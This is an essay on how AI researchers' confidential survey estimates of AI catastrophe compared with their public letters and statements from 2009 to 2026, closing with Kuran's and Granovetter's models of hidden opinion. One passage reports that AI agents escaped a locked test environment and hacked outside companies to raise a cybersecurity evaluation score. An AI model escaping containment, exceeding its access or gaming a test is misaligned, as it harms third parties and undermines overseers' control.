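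Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to her invitation to an AI Impacts survey because she generally ignores unsolicited requests for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract more junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. Highly cited authors were indeed less likely to reply, but their answers about risk hardly differed from everyone else's. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. The expansion to six venues still did not include them, and researchers there may well see the risks differently.

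Some researchers were suspicious of the survey's funding because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has backed campaigns on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents to reduce non-response bias.

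Another complaint was that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts says that it assigned the versions at random, so each group is a fair sample of all respondents, and that about 95% of respondents in 2023 answered one of the versions. That answers the complaint for 2023, when the smallest group had 655 people. But in 2022 the general version had only 149 answers and the version about losing control had 162. If 47% of the field put the risk at 10% or more, as the larger 2023 sample suggests, a group of 149 would produce a median of 10% nearly a quarter of the time. The 2022 median could easily have been 10% instead of 5%, and the 2024 result would then have looked like no change.

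The hardest objection to answer is that respondents have no training in estimating small probabilities and may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, some college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of a group that saw no examples. AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many respondents wrote 10% or far more, and that these answers can't all be failed attempts to write a tiny number.

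These are good reasons to think that people who answer 5% don't actually believe the chance is one in a million, but they don't show that the answer reflects a worked-out belief. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi found it contradictory that so many people could give extinction a 10% chance without expressing "extreme" concern, as he would in their place. Part of the mismatch comes from the questions, since respondents rated their concern about particular scenarios over the next thirty years, while most of the extinction questions had no deadline. But part is probably that people write down a probability without thinking through what it implies.

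AI Impacts' best evidence against bias from activists comes from its least engaged respondents. It asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The 5% figure therefore did not result from people who care deeply about AI risk volunteering in large numbers.

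The test is less demanding than it sounds because so many answers are bunched at 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. Even if every one of them had answered 10% or more on the impact question, removing them all would have left its median at 5%. Also, someone who can't remember thinking about a subject may write 5% only to mean that the outcome is unlikely but can't be ruled out. If many people use 5% that way, the median can stay there for years while the people who do have opinions change them.

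### Asking the same people again

A panel survey, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, avoids several of these problems. It removes chance differences between samples and shows movement in both directions. If thirty people in a hundred become more worried and thirty become less worried, a survey of new respondents will show no change, while a panel will show all sixty changes and let researchers ask each person for a reason.

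The gain in precision can be large. When the same n people answer twice, the standard error of the change in their mean is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the spread of the answers and ρ is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answer. With two separate samples, ρ is zero. Suppose that the spread is 23 percentage points and the correlation is 0.8. A panel of 339 people then measures the change to within about 0.8 points, against 1.8 points for two fresh samples of 339. Fresh samples would need about 1,700 people each to do as well.

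*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a real panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since June 2025. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies, a group that ESPAI probably undercounts. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their forecasts, whereas ESPAI takes about 15 minutes. The institute also puts the questions to the public and to "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

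Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. That uncertainty matters when interpreting a change in a single number, because a researcher who thinks the answer could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 20% may write 5% one year and 10% the next without having learned anything.

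Panels have weaknesses too. Members drop out, remember their earlier answers, and may stick to them to stay consistent. Writing out their reasoning about AI every month also makes members unlike ordinary researchers. The institute chose its experts for prominence, so the panel represents the people policymakers would consult rather than the whole field.

The latest figures on risk come from a survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

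| Median expert, AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This design comes closer than ESPAI to separating a change in expected timing from a change in expected danger. Suppose an expert accepts the figures for 2100, gives rapid progress a 23% chance and, for simplicity, assigns the same risk to every slower scenario. Her overall estimate is just under 4%. If a new model then leads her to think rapid progress is 50% likely, her estimate rises to 6%, although neither figure in the last column has changed. By repeating the survey, the institute could see which part of her belief had changed.

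The 23% was the average expert's answer for the "rapid" progress scenario in LEAP's first waves, and its meaning is disputed. Respondents predicted what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answer may not be a probability, since someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" would also answer 23%. The same reader had earlier objected that the institute reported the figures as the chance of each scenario, not the chance that it would be the closest match, and the institute agreed to correct that.

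Experts can also take part in a Delphi study, in which they answer the same questions repeatedly and usually see the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. This method is good for finding out where a group settles, but it can't easily distinguish people who were persuaded by new evidence or a better argument from people who moved towards the average to match the others.

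The 272 experts in the Delphi study judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. LEAP's estimate for the same year was 1% even under rapid progress, but its question required the deaths of over 800 million people. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

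LEAP began two years after the extinction statement, so it can't show what its members believed before they heard it. The institute's closest earlier measurement is its 2022 tournament. According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert there gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament asked about extinction, while LEAP asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which should be more likely. The tournament also had so few AI experts that the 95% confidence interval around their 3% ran from 0.49% to 10%, and LEAP's 2026 estimates for 2100 under both slow and rapid progress fall within that interval.

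## What AI researchers said in public from 2009 to 2026

The public record starts earlier than the surveys, and people put their names to it, so readers can compare what one researcher said at different times. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading colleagues to consider the long-term effects of their work. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants.

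Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group within the panel suggested telling the outside world about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Panelists still wanted more research on checking what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

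The summary gave the panel's general view but not the range of its members' opinions. One panelist, David McAllester, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves someday, and considered this very dangerous. Still, anyone who warned of an AI catastrophe in 2009 was contradicting a panel of eminent colleagues who wanted to reassure the public about that risk.

Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later said in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, that the panelists had felt that warnings came from outside AI and were "too alarmist", but that about five years later the sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He said the reason was that researchers were finally getting machines to see and hear, after more than fifty years of trying. Selman was well placed to observe this change, and by his account evidence changed minds long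 before ChatGPT. But he was talking mostly about how close human-level AI seemed, and AI Impacts didn't run its first survey until 2016, so there is no confidential measurement to check his account against.

### The January 2015 letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted over 70 signatories on 11 January. The count has since reached 11,251, according to Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). (That page gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date, more than nine months after CSER reported the letter.)

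The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" once in the body of the letter without naming any, and they did not mention extinction. In the most dramatic passage, which was about the benefits, they wrote that ending disease and poverty was not unfathomable.

The letter's wording was so mild that people who disagreed completely about the danger could all sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and one of the best-known sceptics. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Katja Grace, who went on to lead the AI Impacts surveys, and at least eight members of the 2009 panel. A signature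 therefore shows that someone thought safety research was respectable, but little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015) argued that "genuine A.I. researchers" weren't worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. It quoted LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of the startup Vicarious, all of whom had signed the letter. Their positions were consistent, because they could support safety research and also think that superintelligence was a long way off, and the article noted that time was a common theme in their answers. But the letter and the article, read separately, could give opposite impressions of how concerned AI researchers were.

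That May, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a similar argument. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, the famous people worried about AI, were not AI researchers, but Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was. Etzioni argued that the dystopian picture confused intelligence with autonomy. He too had signed the letter, and he had sat on the 2009 panel.

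### Etzioni's poll of 2016

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honoured for sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni gave them the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

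Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked respondents for a date, not whether AI was a threat to humanity. He had called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that respondents who gave that answer saw no threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as unworried, although he was worried.

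The reply is right about the poll. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, then drew a conclusion about how dangerous it would be if it did. Three quarters of his respondents expected it to arrive eventually, but he hadn't asked what they thought would happen after that.

Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with existential ones, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median for "extremely bad" alone was 5%.

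In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting in his article an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. A senior researcher had mocked the subject's best-known author to a magazine, and the magazine had printed it. This is only one remark, but it gives some idea of the reception a worried researcher might have expected in 2016. Etzioni's own view was closer to his critics' than the headlines suggested. He told Inverse, a science and culture website, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

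Russell kept arguing the point in public. His IEEE Spectrum article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* disputed colleagues' claims that superintelligence was impossible. One such claim came from a major report by AI100, a long-running study of AI's future, which forecast "no race of superhuman robots". He was surprised to hear this from AI researchers, since researchers usually claim that their field's goal can be reached.

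### March and May 2023

The two texts of 2023 were much blunter, and they differ in ways that affect how to interpret the signatures. The first, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, but the institute released it at the end of the month. The signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not use the word "extinction". They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, so someone who cared only about those could have signed in good conscience.

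Anyone could sign the pause letter on its website, so the number of signatures has grown from about 1,000 in the first days to 31,810. The Decoder listed early signatories including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Russell, language-model critic Gary Marcus and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 made the news by saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers were stricter this time and verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The organisers first showed the text to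 a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed it. The press release also mentions signatories from outside AI, including philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic specialists.

At least some of them were not saying anything new. Russell had signed the 2015 letter, argued with Etzioni in 2016 and signed the pause letter in March. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had written a paper on AI safety in 2016, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong".

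A second group had been on record with something much milder. Hinton, Hassabis, Sutskever and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, had all signed the 2015 letter about "pitfalls". So had Bengio, whose statements went up in steps. In 2015 he was one of Popular Science's calm researchers. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from the institute he founded, has him signing the pause letter on 29 March 2023, and by 30 May he had signed a statement about extinction. (Hinton and Bengio have both given their own accounts of what changed, which are a separate kind of evidence.)

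Some people who signed the May 2023 statement may have been taking a public position for the first time. They include Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the standard one on deep learning; David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo; and the security researcher Dawn Song. None of them is among the prominent names on the 2015 letter, but this is weak evidence that they had not spoken publicly before, because the full 2015 list has thousands of names and people can speak in lectures or interviews without signing anything.

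Some signatories of the May statement had not spoken publicly about AI risk before, but many of the most famous ones had, and were now willing to sign a stronger sentence. Either a change in belief or a change in what was safe to say could explain this.

There were also far fewer signatories than researchers with some concern. If all 350 signatories had been among the roughly 20,000 authors on AI Impacts' list, they would have made up less than 2% of it, while over a third of the researchers surveyed that autumn gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If every signatory had raised their estimate from 1% to 50% that spring, the share of the field at 10% or above would have risen by less than two points, and the median would still have been 5%. The survey median therefore cannot be used to tell whether the signatories changed their minds.

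### The sceptics

Neither LeCun nor any of the leaders of Meta (formerly Facebook), where he worked, had signed when Roose's article appeared. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement for most people, who may dislike open letters or never have seen this one, but for LeCun it fits with his other public statements. In 2015 he told Popular Science that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy, and called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated", though he added that people had misread the comparison. He also said in those years that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising was worth thinking about and taking precautions against, much as bioethics panels had prepared for genetic engineering.

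LeCun's position is fairly close to the 2015 letter, which he signed without apparent reluctance. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with him, signed a statement that he would not sign. They had changed their position since 2015, at least in public, while he had kept his.

Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, has been sceptical for about as long. He sat on the 2009 panel, and in 2015 reporters regularly cited him as someone who understood the technology and found talk of killer AI silly. People like LeCun and Ng matter for the argument about social pressure. Before 2023 their view was the comfortable one to express, so we learn little from the fact that they expressed it. Saying the same thing took more independence after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories had signed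 the May statement.

### From 2024 to the autumn of 2025

There is only patchy evidence that the heads of the AI companies, who warned of extinction in 2023, went quiet once they had money to raise and regulation to avoid. Altman is the strongest example. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for regulation, supported licences for makers of the largest models, and joined two OpenAI colleagues in proposing an international body modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear programmes. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described him as "a leading proponent of AI acceleration".

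That sounds like a softening, but it is a reporter's label for Altman's policy, not for how likely he thought extinction was. He could have thought extinction just as likely in 2025 as in 2023 and still wanted OpenAI to move quickly. In 2023 he was already warning about the technology while racing to build it. The label also doesn't cover Hassabis or Amodei.

The Future of Life Institute's campaigns give a second, rougher indication. In October 2023 the institute and a youth group, Encode Justice, backed three US licensing policies covering both present harms and emerging threats. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter that included "ungoverned AI" as one of four concerns, alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The letter drew 2,672 signatures. In the autumn of 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*,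 whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

This is a much stronger demand than a six-month pause, and it has 134,015 signatures. That total is better evidence of public opinion than of researchers' opinion, because it is several times the number of authors at the six main venues. Campaigners also decide when to write letters, so a gap between letters may only mean that they were busy with something else.

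### July to September 2026

The next wave of public statements came from inside the companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

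A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By 2 August the number had reached 1,324, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

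The signatories opened by writing that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed" and that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools would be used to slow down if that ever became necessary. By September, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that the employees had urged the government to coordinate a global slowdown, which goes a good deal further than the request MLex quoted.

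The July 2026 letter asked for less than the pause letter of March 2023, and its signers had more to lose. More than a thousand laboratory employees signed it, whereas few had signed the pause letter, and their employers' approval must have helped. Collecting that many names across rival companies in a week is hard, so the organisers had probably started before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of racing to build systems they could not control. He claimed that the people building AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to keep AI systems in line with human values, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. (A summary at the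 top of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade", which would leave only about three years.)

Hubinger's figure is far above the LEAP panel's median for a catastrophe, which was 5% by 2050 even with rapid AI progress. Without a deadline, though, it would have been ordinary in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, where about half of respondents answered 10% or more. It was unusual for a named employee of a leading laboratory to give such a figure, and to attach a date.

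Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported further support on 10 September. Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2016 safety paper with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had already signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student at Berkeley. His "now" and "very near term" suggest that his view of the timing changed, since he already considered the subject serious.

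Others were not persuaded. The Los Angeles Times described optimists who think that even a very strong AI would need people to build things for it in the physical world, which would make the worst attacks easy to stop. It also described cynics who suspect the big companies of exaggerating the danger to bring about rules that keep out smaller competitors. The cynics' theory explains a company's endorsement better than it explains a resignation.

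### The statements beside the survey rounds

| When | In public | In confidence (AI Impacts medians) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AAAI panel: "low likelihood" of radical outcomes | no survey |
| January 2015 | Open letter: "potential pitfalls" | no survey |
| 2016 | Etzioni's poll, and Dafoe and Russell's reply | 5%, "extremely bad" outcome |
| June to August 2022 | | 5%, "extremely bad" outcome; 5%, extinction or disempowerment |
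| March to May 2023 | Pause letter: "loss of control"; May statement: "extinction" | |
| October 2023 | | 5% on both questions |
| December 2024 | | 10%, extinction or disempowerment |
| Autumn 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | no survey |
| July to September 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier"; the warnings after Coxon's resignation | no survey |

Between 2016 and October 2023, researchers went from arguing in magazines about whether AI risk was a serious subject to signing a one-sentence statement about extinction, but the median confidential answer stayed at 5%. The only sign of a rise in the confidential answers comes in December 2024, about a year and a half after the biggest burst of public statements and well before the next one.

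Public statements about AI risk seem to come in bursts, around events such as the release of GPT-4 or the OpenAI breach, while answers in confidential surveys change slowly if at all. A burst can come from people who already held the view and finally have an occasion to state it, or from a small group whose beliefs have changed a great deal. The AI Impacts surveys probably undercount laboratory staff, who dominated the 2026 burst, so the surveys could miss such a change. In 2024 public statements and private beliefs may have moved in opposite directions for a while, with warnings fading as confidential estimates rose. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise was small and the fading is inferred from a label for Altman and the timing of some campaign letters.

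It is too late to find out whether experts' beliefs changed in 2023 or only what they said in public, but it may be easier for 2026. The LEAP panel answered questions on catastrophic risk about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. If the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people the same questions again, it will have their answers from before and after a wave of public alarm.

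## How widely held concern can stay hidden and then surface at once

Public statements about AI risk have come in bursts, and Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification suggests one reason. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise people, with the Iranian revolution as an example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

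Once the Shah had gone, writers easily found causes for his fall, from the brutality of his police to his economic policies. Kuran argues that nobody had seen these causes at work beforehand because people who wanted change kept quiet for as long as the opposition looked weak, so even they didn't know how many others felt the same way.

### What a person weighs before speaking

Someone with an unpopular opinion might consider what she would achieve by voicing it, what it would do to her reputation, and how much she would dislike saying something she doesn't believe. Kuran leaves the achievement out of his model, because one voice among thousands changes almost nothing and people know it. That leaves

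V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x)

x is her private preference, on a scale from 0 (the established view) to 1 (the unpopular one), and y is the preference she states in public. R is what she gains in reputation, which grows with the number of people already on the side she publicly supports. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. She chooses the y that makes V largest, so she hides her view when she would gain more in reputation by joining the popular side than she would lose in integrity. Kuran defines x as the position she would take in a secret ballot, so an anonymous survey comes closest to measuring it directly.

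Suppose, for illustration, that each side's reputational reward equals the share of people who publicly support it, and that people care about integrity as much as reputation. Someone then voices the unpopular view once the share of people already doing so passes 1 − x, where x is how strongly they privately hold it, from 0 to 1. A firm believer with x at 0.9 speaks once more than 10% of her colleagues have, and a lukewarm one at 0.6 speaks once more than 40% have.

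If reputation matters twice as much, perhaps because hiring committees have started to pay attention, the firm believer waits for 30% of others to speak and the lukewarm one waits for 45%. The added pressure most affects the people who would otherwise have spoken first. It also moves everyone's tipping point closer to 50%, so if people do start to speak, others follow more quickly.

Two of the simplifications in Kuran's model fit a scientific field badly. He leaves out one reason to speak early, which is that a famous researcher may reasonably think her voice will change something. He also assumes that everybody publicly backs one side or the other, whereas a researcher can avoid the subject. Staying silent compromises her integrity less than lying would, so concern should be easier to hide in a research field than dissent was in Iran when people had to applaud the Shah.

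### The person who needs two others instead of one

A person's threshold is the number of people who must already be speaking before she joins in. The term comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) imagines 100 people milling around in a square, where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

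Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. He imagines newspapers reporting "a crowd of radicals" in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens in the second, although only one person's threshold differs between the two crowds.

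The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people taking part at step t, and F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when the people already taking part bring in nobody new.

A person's threshold depends on both what she thinks and what she stands to lose by saying so. Imagine two scientific societies, each with 100 members who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Their thresholds match those of Granovetter's two crowds. The societies differ only in that one member of the second is up for promotion, which raises her threshold. An open letter would collect 100 signatures in the first society and one in the second, even though the members' private beliefs are identical.

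The result doesn't depend on thresholds being so evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people riot, and if it is slightly higher, nearly all 100 do. Chance also matters. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 51% of these crowds, either nobody riots or only one person does, because the crowd lacks someone willing to go first or second.

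People are also influenced more by friends than by strangers. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a man has a threshold of 50%. He would not join if he knew nobody there. But 20 of the people in the crowd are his friends, and 15 of them are rioting. If he gives each friend double weight, the rioters seem to him to make up 52.5% of the crowd, so he joins. In a field where people train in a few laboratories and stay in touch, a few well-connected people could do more to start a wave of others speaking out than many scattered ones.

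### An event that lowers everyone's threshold

A single event can lead a whole group to speak at once. Suppose that in a group of 100, six people would each speak after five others had, and the other 94 would speak after 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 99 others had. Nobody speaks, because nobody will go first. Then an event makes the subject less embarrassing and lowers the number each person needs by four. The six most willing people now need only one other person to speak before them, but still nobody will go first, so an outsider would notice no change.

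If the event lowers thresholds by four, nobody speaks, but if it lowers them by five, six people speak immediately. Six more follow, then another six, until all 100 have spoken. Nobody's opinion has to change in either case.

Private opinion can also change without any public sign. In one of Kuran's examples, the opposition has no public supporters, and a wave will start only if people come to expect that more than 20% of the population will join. Kuran then supposes that a fifth of the population comes to fully support the opposition's programme in private. Nobody speaks out yet, because each of these supporters expects to be alone, but an expectation of 15% would now be enough to start a wave. Opinion can therefore shift years before the public wave, so we can infer little from the date of the wave about when people changed their minds.

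In Kuran's example, a change in how many allies people expect to have, or in the rewards and penalties for speaking, can start a wave. For instance, people might learn how many others have been hiding the same view. But the wave can last only if enough people are already discontented. With few private supporters and strong penalties, no change in expectations, however large, will start a lasting wave.

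Thresholds can also fall because people have become more worried. A researcher alarmed by GPT-4 has more reason to speak, so she needs fewer others to speak first, and some researchers may not need any. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without taking a cue from each other. If new AI systems alarmed hundreds of researchers separately, their statements would also come in a burst, even if none of them had been hiding concern or imitating the others.

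A weakness of the theory of hidden opinion is that it can explain almost any surprise afterwards. In the Substack post *Preference Falsification* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein links the idea to the French Revolution, the Arab Spring, and the elections of both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Granovetter admits that nobody can measure people's thresholds for acting with much confidence in advance. He suggests inferring them from the order in which people act, but calls this tautological because the results are bound to fit the events they came from.

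Granovetter reports that David Dozier, in a 1977 dissertation, estimated thresholds for women adopting family planning in 18 Korean villages, then used them to predict adoption in five others. The predictions beat standard methods only when women's characteristics explained at least about half of the variation in thresholds, and some of those characteristics could not have been measured beforehand. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a 2019 paper that tested Kuran's theory in computer simulations, starts from the fact that sudden waves are possible but rare. Silence usually doesn't end in a wave, so a sudden wave alone is not much evidence that people were hiding their views.

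### When people misjudge what others think

People set their thresholds for speaking up partly by guessing how listeners will react. A researcher who thinks that one colleague in ten shares her worry will want many others to speak before she does. If she knew that half of them shared it, two or three might be enough. But she judges her colleagues' opinions mainly by what they say, and they are all keeping quiet for the same reason. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. It can last indefinitely because each person's silence encourages the others to stay silent.

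The best-measured case comes from Saudi Arabia, where custom gives husbands the final say on whether their wives work, and few wives work outside the home. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home.

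Each man also guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low. Part of that error may come from uncertainty rather than a misread norm, since a true share of 87% leaves far more room to guess too low than too high. But the men's mistakes affected what they did. The team showed a random half the real result, then offered every man a choice between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

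| | Not told the result | Told the result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| The same, among men who had not guessed too high | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| The same, among men who had guessed too high | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

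The differences in sign-ups (across all the men), applications and interviews are statistically significant, but the difference in employment is not. The men reported the later outcomes themselves, and Bursztyn and colleagues had no follow-up answers from 24% of the original group. The evidence for a contrast between men who had guessed too high and the rest is also weaker than the table suggests, because a direct test of that difference was not statistically significant.

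To check whether the men had only said what they thought foreigners or fellow Saudis wanted to hear, the researchers ran a national online survey of about 1,500 men and gave half of them a list experiment. In this method, people see several statements and report only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others don't, and the difference between the average counts gives the share who agree with it. That share was 80%, against 82% among men who answered directly, so the men had apparently been honest.

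In another survey, many men said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. On average, men who rarely discussed it had large misperceptions, and men who often discussed it had very small ones. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that misperceptions persist when people don't discuss the subject.

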